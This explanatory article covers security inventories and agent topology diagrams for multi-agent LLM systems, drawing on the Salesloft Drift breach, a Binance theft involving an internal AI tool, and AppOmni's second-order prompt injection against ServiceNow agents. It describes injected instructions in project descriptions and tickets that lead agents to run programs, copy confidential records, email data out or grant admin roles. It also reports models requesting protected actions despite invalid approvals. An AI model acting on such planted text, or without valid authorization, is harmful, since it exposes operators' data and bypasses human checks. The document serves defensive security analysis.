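# Inventories of tools and downstream systems, and agent topology diagrams, as security baselines for multi-agent LLM systems

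## What the inventory and the topology diagram record

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of agents that divide a task among themselves and act on other software to finish it. Each agent is a program that gives a large language model (LLM) instructions, memory and tools so that it can choose and take actions. Businesses use these systems for customer support, purchasing and data analysis, so the agents need access to customer accounts, payment systems and company files.

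The inventory of a multi-agent LLM system is a current record of its agents, the tools each one can call, the credentials those tools use, the systems the calls affect and the people responsible. The topology diagram is a drawing or graph of the same agents, tools and systems, with the connections along which instructions, data and authority pass. A security team can use the two together to estimate how far harm could spread if an attacker took over one agent or stole one credential, and will tend to underestimate the spread if it has only one of the documents.

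### From a request to a changed record

Suppose a customer asks a company's support service to correct the billing address on an account. The message goes to a coordinating agent (developers often say "orchestrator"), which determines what the job needs and assigns the account change to a specialist agent. The specialist has a list of tools, which are functions an agent can call to read or change something outside the model. The specialist's model selects the tool that updates accounts and writes a call with the account number and new address. Ordinary software around the model then executes the call, which changes the record, and adds the result as text to the specialist's context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The specialist reports to the coordinator, which tells the customer.

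*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the operator, a party that never appears in this exchange. The operator is the organisation that chose the model and the tools, set the policies and issued the credentials. The paper defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or retrieve information, so a tool that only looks things up still belongs in the inventory.

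The account tool may well come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Granados (2026) describes the problem it was meant to fix: a model without tools lists the steps, and the user carries them out one at a time. Developers now download the standard's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), and Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Names alone won't distinguish that many tools, because under the Model Context Protocol specification tool names should be unique only within one server, and server names can clash as well. An inventory entry for "search" therefore doesn't identify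 the tool unless it also identifies the server.

The tool also needs permission from the accounts database to change the address. It presents an access token, a digital credential that lets software act in another system without a password. The database checks the token but doesn't receive the customer's message or the reasoning that led to the call, so it can't distinguish a legitimate address change from one that nobody asked for.

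A downstream system is any system a tool call can read or change, including systems that change automatically as a result. The accounts database is one. If the invoicing and shipping software copy new addresses from it overnight, they are downstream systems too. The tool's description probably mentions neither, so someone has to find them by asking what reads from the database.

Two kinds of edge connect agents. A delegation edge lets one agent give another a task, such as the edge from the coordinator to the specialist. An influence edge carries one agent's output into another's context, whether or not the first agent can give the second orders. The specialist's report reaches the coordinator along an influence edge. Agents can also influence each other without sending messages. In an example program from *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two agents share a stored session, so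 whatever one of them writes there can reach the other later.

### Prompt injection, least privilege and blast radius

Influence edges matter for security mostly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A language model takes in its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, and no known method reliably keeps the two apart. The attacker can type the text into a chat or hide it in material the agent will fetch. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a coding assistant that downloads a software project, reads a line in the project's description telling AI systems to fetch and run a certain program, and runs it. In the support system, the malicious text could be in an old ticket. The coordinator might read it and pass it to the specialist, which normally gets its work from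 the coordinator.

Least privilege is the older idea that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. It is attractive here because it does not depend on the model resisting anything. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an agent with no tool for contacting the outside world cannot send documents there, whatever text gets into its context. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five agencies from allied countries co-wrote, describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to save trouble. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. Other agents have also come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs.

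Blast radius is the harm that could follow if one component is compromised or makes an error. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) applies the term to plain mistakes, with no attacker involved: a false statement that would only have misinformed a chatbot's user can lead to a wrong payment or a corrupted database once an agent acts on it.

### What each document leaves out

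The simplest inventory is a list of tools for each agent. In the program from *AgentFlow*, a research agent can only search the web, and a separate operations agent can send email. Someone reviewing the list row by row would readily approve the research agent. But the program also lets the research agent hand work to the operations agent, so text from a web page can reach an outgoing email, and neither row shows that route. Wang and colleagues built software that reads an agent program's source code and draws such routes, with separate edges for transfers of control and flows of data. Across 5,399 real agent programs, it found 238 risks of untrusted input reaching a privileged tool. These are possible paths in code, not observed attacks, and they may not all pass through a second agent, but reviewers working from a list of tools would have had to find them unaided.

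A diagram of agents and arrows doesn't show what the credentials permit. Two companies could draw the same diagram of the support system even if one company's token let its holder change addresses and the other's let its holder delete the whole customer table.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits one workflow into three structures. The communication graph specifies which agents can deliver messages to which. The authorization structure lists the sets of people or credentials whose joint signature approves an action, such as any two of three named managers. The execution graph records who can request the action from the tool and whether the tool checks the approval before acting. In the paper's example of a $100 expense claim, a line on the communication graph lets an agent forward a signed approval but doesn't give it the right to sign one or access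 to the payment tool.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments show why a topology diagram has to mark the check at a tool as well as the arrow from agent to tool. In trials where the proof of approval was invalid, the models Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of cases. The check, which the researchers built to reject invalid proofs, stopped every request. A diagram with only the arrow would look the same whether all of those requests succeeded or none did. The check does not verify facts, though, and the researchers also found that a false claim could get through when it carried valid signatures from compromised signers.

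Diagrams also get direction wrong when their arrows show only authority. Every path then ends at a tool, so an email inbox looks like an endpoint. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where text came from and where it can go. The inbox is in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can put instructions in it.

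So the two documents need to use the same names for the same tools, and each line that ends in a system needs a credential attached. Even then, they describe what could happen and cannot explain what happened in a particular run. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have prompted it, and a static inventory cannot distinguish the two. Investigators need records from the run itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such record, a graph that starts with a user and a text-message agent. The graph gains another node when a second agent, which manages system settings, becomes involved, whereas a topology diagram has to include the settings agent before anyone has used it. The software discards the graph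 when the round ends.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Security teams use "baseline" in two senses, both of which apply here and appear in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A baseline can be the set of controls a system must have to satisfy law, regulation or policy, or it can be the system's hardware, software and documentation at a given point in time. NIST's entry for *baseline configuration* narrows the second sense to a specification that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that can change only through a change control procedure.

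For multi-agent systems, the minimum requirement might be a rule that no system goes live without an inventory and a diagram, or that every tool has a named owner. The approved state is the specific inventory and diagram that someone signed on a given date. A company can easily have one without the other. It can meet its rule at launch and then let both documents go out of date, which leaves it with no current record to compare the running system against. Or it can keep an accurate, approved record of a system whose purchasing agent should never have had access to payments.

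Most of the day-to-day value probably comes from comparing the approved record with the running system. A new tool, a token with wider permissions or an extra delegation edge should each show up as a difference worth investigating. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a record of tools, reachable data, credentials and approvals for such comparisons, which reviewers can compare between versions, sign and attach to a release decision. The paper contrasts this record with attack benchmarks, which measure how an agent behaves on selected tasks, so a good score does not show whether a new release gave the agent another credential.

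NIST's text for the control CM-2, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-2* page reproduces, already puts component information and network topology in a single approved record, the baseline configuration, and calls for new baselines as systems change. Agent systems differ from earlier systems in how often and where they change.

### How this differs from an ordinary asset inventory

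An ordinary IT inventory typically lists system names, software owners, version numbers, licences, hardware specifications, machine names and network addresses, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8* page. The formal requirement is less specific. The *Configuration Management* page of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, says only that the inventory must reflect the system accurately and include all its components. The organisation decides what to record about each component and how often to review the inventory. A team can therefore list agents, tools and tokens, but the usual fields don't prompt it to, and some assumptions behind those fields don't hold for agents.

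An agent's language model determines its course of action, which is how Wibowo and Polyzos distinguish agents from predefined workflows that execute set steps. An inventory therefore has to cover what the system could do, because one based on what it usually does will miss things. For the same reason, the software from *AgentFlow* draws every transfer that a program permits and does not try to predict a run.

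Permissions can also be risky in combination. An agent that can both read confidential files and send external email can leak the files, even if each permission is acceptable alone. Conventional access control would allow this because it judges each request separately. Muruaga tested a system that tracks earlier actions in a session and blocks forbidden combinations. When the attacker's tool call was inserted directly into the session, bypassing the model's judgement, the system reduced data theft on the AgentDojo benchmark from 75–100% to zero. It also reduced useful work completed by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. The method needs a complete list of forbidden combinations, and writing one probably requires an inventory of what each tool does.

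Ordinary inventories also depend on somebody being able to notice when a component is installed, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server's tools to change over time. The MCP documentation for Python developers includes a tool that adds another tool to the running server when an agent calls it. The July 2026 specification lets clients cache the tool list for a period the server suggests, and servers notify only subscribed clients of changes. An inventory program that neither subscribes nor requests the list again will keep displaying an old one. Servers may also return different lists depending on the caller's authorization, so a scan with a low-privilege token can miss the tools a security team cares about most. The team should not take a tool's stated behaviour on trust either, because the MCP specification tells clients to treat such annotations as untrusted unless they come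 from a trusted server. Agents can also appear at run time. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some systems create sub-agents, sometimes in ways operators cannot see.

An inventory for agents needs to record who can write the text that each tool returns, as well as what the tool can change. Ordinary inventories have no field for this. Conventional software has always had flaws that let hostile input trigger unintended commands, but engineers can usually treat those as bugs in a particular interface and fix them. Agents, however, normally act on what they read. Li and colleagues list the entry points for text: retrieved documents, tool outputs, stored memories and messages from other agents. For example, a company wiki and a payment system may have no network connection between them, and a network diagram will correctly show none. But if one agent reads the wiki and can influence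 another that makes payments, a sentence on the wiki can still lead to a payment, possibly weeks later if it passes through an agent's memory.

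## The Salesloft Drift breach and the search for every connected system

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot made by the software company Salesloft, to copy records from the customer databases of hundreds of companies. Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors and connected it to their other software. Many connected it to Salesforce, a service that stores records of customers, sales and support requests.

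Drift was one vendor's chat agent, not a multi-agent system. The breach is still useful because several victims published accounts of how they worked out what the chatbot could reach, a task that an inventory is supposed to make easier.

Drift needed a credential for each connection. For Salesforce, it used an access token issued under the widely used OAuth standard. An administrator approves the connection once, Salesforce issues the token, and Drift stores it for later requests. Anyone who copies the token can normally use it too.

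### From a GitHub account to 700 organisations

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and posted the findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. By early September, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Mandiant later reported that they copied secrets from environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. Those secrets may have let them move from GitHub to AWS.

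Google first described the breach publicly on 26 August, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The article dated the thefts from Salesforce customers to 8–18 August. The attackers had queried accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported large volumes of data. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. His colleague Tyler McLellan said a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Salesforce, in the same article, called the number of affected customers small. The Hacker News lists the security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Tanium among those affected.

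The web infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its own breach. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and requested a list of every type of record it held. Over the next two days they studied how the support team handled cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 16 August they counted the cases. The next day they logged in from a different address, exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job to hide the export.

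Salesloft posted its first notice on 19 August, telling customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. The next day, Salesloft worked with Salesforce to revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Google repeated the assurance in its report of 26 August, attributing it to Salesloft.

The assurance was wrong. In an update on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for a separate integration called Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to a guide cited in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. Google kept its estimate of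 700 organisations after the update, so the figure may leave out companies that had connected Drift only to tools other than Salesforce.

### Keys inside the stolen support tickets

The attackers wanted the customer records mainly for the credentials inside them. Google's investigators saw them search the stolen data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service companies use to store and analyse data. CyberScoop reports that they also searched for credentials for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to a company's internal network from outside.

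Suppose an engineer had pasted an AWS key into a support ticket stored in Salesforce. The attackers could use the key to enter an AWS account that Drift had never connected to. A topology diagram of Drift would have shown its connection to Salesforce but not the AWS account.

Cloudflare searched its own stolen cases and found 104 working API tokens that it had issued to customers. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. But on 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers had tested another token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. That token was invalid, and Cloudflare could not establish where it came from, though it suggests another Drift customer as one possible source. If that is right, the attackers were trying tokens from one victim's records on another company's systems about a day after the first known thefts.

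The number of later break-ins this led to is harder to establish. When Google published its report, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials further. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that the criminal group ShinyHunters has since claimed to have used secrets from the Drift data to break into Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the group also said it broke into the outsourcing company Telus Digital with Google Cloud credentials from the same data. Both companies confirmed that they had been breached, but the evidence for a link to Drift is the attackers' own claims. ShinyHunters gave journalists samples of Telus data, which show that it had the data but do not show how it got in.

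The explanation is at least plausible, because cancelling Drift's tokens did not cancel the other credentials in the records. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni says in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) that the stolen keys and tokens stay valid until each customer replaces them. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, five months after the thefts, and the news site BleepingComputer traced those demands to the Drift data too.

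### What each customer had to find out

After Google's update, security teams at companies that used Drift had to find out several things, ideally within hours, because any token they missed might still work.

| What the team had to find out | Inventory field that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which systems had the company connected to Drift? | Connected systems, including retired connections |
| Which tokens and keys did Drift hold? | Each credential's type, where it is stored and who can revoke it |
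| What could each credential do? | Permissions: which records it can read, change or export |
| Whose systems and data were involved? | Owner of each downstream system, and the outside parties whose data it holds |
| Which other secrets could the attackers have found there? | Kinds of data in each system, including anything people can paste into it |

Salesloft told customers to look up their integrations in Drift's own settings. On 5 September it took Drift offline, and customers could not get back in until after 16 September. A company that had not copied the list before the shutdown would presumably have had to check each service it used for a connection to Drift. An inventory stored only in the product it describes is therefore unreliable when that product is under investigation.

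A list of current integrations could also miss old ones. The security company SpyCloud was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but still had to shut off a token after the breach. Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated the token when the contract ended, which seems right. An inventory entry should stay until someone has confirmed that the credential no longer works, because deleting it when the contract ends would hide this problem.

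The type of credential determined who had to act. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens itself by replacing keys that it managed centrally. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, secret strings they created in those services and gave to Drift. Clari/Salesloft told these customers to revoke the keys in each service themselves. A team that had recorded only that Drift was connected, and not the type of credential, would not have known whether it had keys to revoke.

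The damage depended heavily on each credential's permissions. The Drift Email tokens gave the attackers access only to the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected. At Cloudflare, by contrast, a credential for a website chatbot let the attackers export the text of the company's support cases.

The search for owners extended to other companies. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and then started checking which of its vendors used Drift. Cloudflare had to warn customers who had written to its support team, though they might never have heard of Drift.

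Responders also needed to know what would stop working if they cut a connection. Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's integrations as a precaution, including those of the main Salesloft sales platform, where investigators had found no malicious activity. Automation rules that depended on updates from Salesforce stopped running. Salesloft's deal-summary agent kept running on the last data it had received, so a person reading its summaries could easily miss that they were out of date. If an inventory records what depends on each connection, the team can warn the affected users when it cuts one.

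### What an inventory would have changed

An inventory alone would not have stopped the theft. The attackers took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, which customers did not control, and the tokens were still valid when the attackers used them. Cloudflare lost its data on 17 August and received notice of the breach on 23 August, so even a complete inventory, if checked only on notice, would have been six days too late to prevent the loss.

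Even a well-informed person could have done little while the theft was happening. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes a US company where the attackers logged in, ran their queries and sent a deletion request, all within a minute. Software from Darktrace, the security company that employs Foulger, suggested disabling the account, but the customer had configured the software to wait for a person to confirm.

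On 20 August, Cloudflare saw no sign that Salesloft's decision to revoke Drift's connections might concern it. If Cloudflare's inventory had named someone responsible for Drift, and that person had been following Salesloft's notices, the investigation might have started three days sooner.

An inventory could have helped more at companies that had connected Drift to other services. From 19 to 28 August, they had the vendor's assurance that they were safe. A company with its own list of Drift's connections could have revoked all of them on the first day, without waiting for investigators to find out which ones the attackers had used. Making this cautious response easier is probably the best argument for an inventory in the Drift case. Cloudflare took the cautious route anyway, disconnecting every outside integration from Salesforce and then reconnecting them one by one with new secrets.

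An inventory would have saved less time on the secrets in the support cases. Cloudflare notified its customers on 2 September, ten days after it learned of the breach, and during that time its staff built software to scan the stolen text for credentials. No inventory would have listed those 104 tokens, and it might not have marked the support cases as a place to look. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send credentials, so somebody working from company policy could reasonably have recorded that the cases contained none. An inventory entry has to reflect what people can type into a system, even if policy doesn't call for it.

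In one case, a restriction on where a token would work stopped the attackers. The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), they failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells identity security and has an interest in this story, but it checked the failed attempts against the indicators Google published, and they matched.

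CyberScoop explains that few companies set such restrictions, because the work is manual and needs information from every vendor involved. Some services do not offer the option. In this case the information was available. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that both vendors had declared their address ranges before the attacks.

An inventory can help with this kind of prevention, because a team has to know that a connection exists, and where its traffic should come from, before it can restrict it. A reviewer who read that a website chatbot could export the text of support cases might also have asked why, and reduced its permissions. But a company that recorded Drift, its permissions and its correct addresses without changing any settings could still have lost everything the token could read.

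### What carries over to several agents

Drift's language model played no known part in the theft. The attackers did not need prompt injection because they could use the stolen tokens from their own computers with ordinary scripts. The breach therefore provides no evidence about delegation or influence edges, or about whether one compromised agent can mislead another.

The risk of keeping many credentials in one place does carry over. In the support system from the previous section, the operator may have given the coordinator only harmless tools and reserved account changes for the specialist agent. But if both agents' tokens are in the same store, an attacker who copies the store gets the specialist's permissions without having to manipulate either agent. The inventory therefore has to record where each token is kept, and the team should estimate the blast radius of the store as well as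 that of each agent.

Like the support tickets, the text that agents accumulate in logs, stored memories and shared sessions will probably include some keys that a user pasted in or a tool returned. An attacker who can read an agent's memory could use those keys to get into systems that none of the agents has a tool for.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 used an AI tool. Binance published an initial report on 3 November, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) follows its account. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered installer while trying to set up an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about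 the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they used a fake recruitment process to get malicious code onto another employee's work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one of them, they found a permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy their own container, which gave them access to the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets, according to NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack*.

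This establishes fairly little about the AI tool. The attackers could use it from one compromised computer to gain control of two more, one of which led to the container permission. Press accounts disagree about what the attackers gained control of. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that it was the engineers' wallets. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) and The Block report that it was the engineers' systems, which fits better with what the attackers did next. None of these accounts names the tool, describes its normal job or lists its permissions. It may or may not have been an agent. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* attributes the access to a flaw in the tool, but the statement it quotes from Binance refers only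 to "compromised internal AI tooling". Binance's investigation continues, and outside security firms are to review it.

The two thefts call for different entries in an inventory. The Drift attackers copied credentials and left the agent alone, so customers most urgently needed a list of tokens to revoke. At Binance the attackers worked through the tool, so responders needed to know which machines it could control and what those machines could do. The theft came nine days after the attackers used the tool, and a record of those connections could have shown responders what to lock down if somebody had noticed the intrusion on 20 October.

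Such a record would have had to cover much more than the AI tool. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, counts overly broad deployment permissions among the parts of the attack that did not need a language model. The permission to deploy containers was on an engineer's device. A complete and accurate inventory of only the credentials issued to the AI tool could still have left that permission out.

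## ServiceNow agents that could call one another by default

Default settings in ServiceNow's Now Assist connected agents to each other, whereas companies had connected Drift to Salesforce on purpose, even if some later forgot. An administrator could easily publish Now Assist agents without knowing they were connected. ServiceNow makes software for running internal services such as IT support and has 8,400 business customers, according to SecurityBrief US. Now Assist is its set of AI features, including agents that read support tickets, update records and send email. ServiceNow's newer documentation calls it Otto, and *ServiceNow unveils Otto & expands AI Control Tower* (Salivio, 2026) reported on a product of that name in May 2026.

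In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published research by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, in which he put text in a support ticket. A Now Assist agent with a harmless job read the ticket and brought in a second agent, which copied confidential text where the attacker could see it. The attack needed no software bug or stolen token.

### The three settings

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. When a task needs another agent, a background component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one, and a second component, the AiA ReAct Engine, delegates the task to it. AppOmni says most users, and even administrators, don't realise these components exist. The Orchestrator could connect two agents under three conditions:

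- The language model supported agent discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents were in the same team. ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team when an administrator deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- The agents were "discoverable". ServiceNow applied this setting automatically when an administrator published an agent.

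None of these required anyone to decide that two agents should be connected. Suppose an administrator published a ticket-summarising agent to the company's main chat assistant in March, and a record-editing agent to the same assistant in June. From June, each agent could call the other, although the administrator had only chosen where employees would find them.

The word "discoverable" probably made it harder for administrators to notice that agents could call one another. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2025), from six months before the research, explains that the assistant invokes a discoverable agent when the agent matches what a user has typed. An administrator who read this would think of employees finding agents and would have no particular reason to consider that agents could also find each other.

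### The intended diagram and the actual one

Costello used two ready-made ServiceNow agents. One read and summarised IT tickets. The other could read, create and update records in many related tables, including the one that holds the tickets.

An administrator diagramming the intended workflows would have drawn two unconnected paths. In one, the summarising agent receives a ticket and returns a summary to whoever asked for it. In the other, the record agent changes a record on an administrator's instruction. A reviewer could reasonably approve both, since the summarising agent can't change anything and the record agent takes instructions from administrators.

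The settings added delegation edges in both directions between the summarising agent and the record agent. Anyone who can open a ticket can write text that the summarising agent will read. The actual graph therefore had a route from the least trusted employee, through a ticket and both agents, to every record the record agent could change.

Costello tried the route with an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. When an administrator used the summarising agent on the planted ticket, that agent called the record agent, which read a ticket the attacker couldn't open and copied its contents into one the attacker owned. ServiceNow's built-in protection against prompt injection was on during this test. In other tests, Costello got agents to email the contents of records out of the company and to give a user the administrator role. AppOmni calls the technique second-order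 prompt injection, because the attacker stores the text in a record and waits for somebody else's agent to read it.

AppOmni's research shows that the route existed and that a model could follow it, but it gives no success rate, so it is hard to say how reliably an attacker could have used the route. There is no sign that anyone did. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry for ServiceNow classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident, and identifies no outside testing of ServiceNow's agents.

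### Counting the connections

In a team of n agents, each can call the other n − 1, so there are up to n(n − 1) directed connections, or 90 for ten agents. Each direction counts separately because the risks differ. A call from the summarising agent to the record agent can carry an outsider's text to a tool that changes records, while a call the other way may be harmless.

An accurate diagram can still obscure how many connections exist between agents. If the administrator draws the Orchestrator in the middle with a line to each agent, ten agents need only ten lines. But the Orchestrator can pass a task from any agent to any other, so those ten lines represent 90 possible connections. Publishing an eleventh agent adds one line to the diagram and 20 possible connections to the system, ten in each direction.

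Splitting the ten agents into two teams of five limits each agent to calling four others, which gives 10 × 4 = 40 connections. An attacker who misleads one agent can then recruit at most four more instead of nine. Five teams of two would leave only ten connections. These are upper limits, since the Orchestrator looks for a suitable agent and may never use most of the pairs.

The total is a crude measure of risk, though. Suppose three of the ten agents read text that outsiders can write, and two others can change records or send email. In a single team, there are 3 × 2 = 6 connections from the first group to the second. Splitting the agents into two teams of five removes all six connections if the two groups are in separate teams, but none if they are in the same team. The total is 40 either way, so an administrator who splits the agents by department or alphabetically may lower the total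 without reducing the risk much.

AppOmni recommends teams that contain only the agents needed for one specific task. This is sensible, but some tasks need the same combination of agents that makes the attack possible. ServiceNow's *Agentic conversations in Virtual Agent* (2026) gives the example of an employee about to go on leave who asks the assistant to look up the status of an IT ticket and email the details to a colleague. Putting the ticket and email agents in separate teams would remove this feature, so a company that wanted to keep it would need some other control.

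Splitting the agents into separate teams removes the delegation edges between the teams, but the diagram still needs an influence edge wherever agents in one team read records that agents in the other can write.

### Whose authority the recruited agent has

By default, a Now Assist agent runs with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text it reads. In Costello's test, an administrator started the conversation, so the record agent could open a ticket that the attacker could not.

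TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which is fair if "privilege" means what an agent's tools can do. But under the default setting, both agents would have had the same administrator's permissions. The summarising agent needed the record agent only because it had no tool for changing records. An inventory of credentials alone would have shown no difference between them.

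If the attacker had started the same conversation from the low-privilege account, ServiceNow's ordinary access rules should have stopped the record agent from reading the confidential ticket, even though the agents, tools and connections would have been the same. The blast radius of a Now Assist agent therefore depends on who is using it, and a security team has to estimate it for the user with the most access who might ask that agent to read an outsider's text.

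This makes restricting agents to administrators less useful than it looks. In Costello's test, only the administrator could use the agents. That kept ordinary employees away from them, but it also meant that every conversation ran with an administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) warns customers that access control lists determine only who can invoke an agent, not what the agent can do afterwards.

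ServiceNow calls the default identity a "dynamic user". The alternative is an "AI user", a dedicated account whose roles (named bundles of permissions) stay the same no matter who invokes the agent. An AI user with few roles would limit the damage when an administrator invokes an agent that reads a malicious ticket. But ServiceNow also offers the AI user as a way to give an agent more permissions than the person using it has. An attacker would then not need to wait for an administrator, because any employee's request could cause the agent to use its elevated permissions.

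Those permissions can also pass from one component to the next. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026), if a workflow runs as an AI user and calls an agent that runs as a dynamic user, the agent starts from the roles of the workflow's AI user. The person who made the request may have none of them.

Role masking is ServiceNow's control for dynamic users. An administrator writes a list of approved roles for an agent, and the agent gets only the roles that are both on the list and held by whoever invokes it:

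agent's roles = invoker's roles ∩ approved roles

For example, if an administrator can manage tickets and user accounts, but the record agent's approved list contains only ticket management, the agent can edit tickets but can't make anyone an administrator. It could probably still copy one ticket into another, because an agent that edits tickets needs permission to read them. Role masking would have prevented the worst of Costello's results, but perhaps not the main one.

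An inventory entry for such an agent has to record that the agent uses the invoker's permissions, which roles the mask allows, and who can invoke it. Naming a credential, as an entry for Drift could, isn't enough.

### ServiceNow's reply and AppOmni's advice

Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which confirmed that it was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News reports that the new text describes the risks of these settings more clearly. Costello called the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

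ServiceNow's position is reasonable, since customers buy these agents to complete tasks that cross several systems, and they can change all the settings involved. But the defaults affected every customer who didn't change them, and a documentation update reaches only those who read it. By contrast, when AppOmni reported a separate vulnerability in the same product on 23 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed it within a week and emailed its customers. A security team that relies on vulnerability notices would have learned about that flaw but could easily have missed the connections between its agents.

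AppOmni recommends four measures:

- Run powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, so that a person approves each action.
- Leave off the system property that overrides supervised mode, `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`.
- Separate agents into teams by task.
- Monitor what agents do, and look for actions that don't fit the original request.

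AppOmni sells a product for the last of these, monitoring ServiceNow agents. It introduced the product, AgentGuard, alongside the research, and Costello's article promotes it without giving figures for how many attacks it catches, which is a reason for caution about the monitoring advice in particular. The other three measures are settings that customers already have, and ServiceNow gives some of the same advice. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, recommends supervised mode for agents that can perform sensitive or critical actions.

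Supervised mode is probably the most useful of the four, because it still works when a task needs an agent that reads text and a powerful agent on the same team. In Costello's test, it would have required an administrator who had asked about one ticket to approve a change to its text, and the administrator might have wondered why. AppOmni slightly overstates the protection by writing that these attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously, since a busy administrator can approve a bad action. It also did not measure how often people notice such actions.

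When an administrator turns on the override property, tools that the inventory lists as supervised can run without approval. A reviewer who checks each tool separately would find nothing wrong, so the inventory has to include system-wide settings that change how the listed components behave.

### What has changed since

ServiceNow has since tightened some of its defaults, mainly those that limit authority and access. The way agents become connected seems to have changed less.

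The clearest apparent change is in how agents become discoverable. AppOmni had found that publishing an agent was enough, but in March 2026 ServiceNow told administrators that they must manually enable agents to make them discoverable in Virtual Agent, its chat assistant. This could be a new default, or the instructions could describe a step that already existed. In May 2025, ServiceNow already required administrators to switch on access through Virtual Agent and choose which assistants could discover the agent, and Costello may have counted that step as part of publishing. If so, administrators still choose an assistant for the agent without choosing which other agents can call it.

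Agents that share an assistant still appear to be connected. In the March 2026 documentation, the Orchestrator plans with the agents configured for the current assistant. ServiceNow now tells administrators to create several assistants, each with a specific scope, which gives them a practical way to separate agents. A company that puts all its agents on one assistant would presumably still get the fully connected graph.

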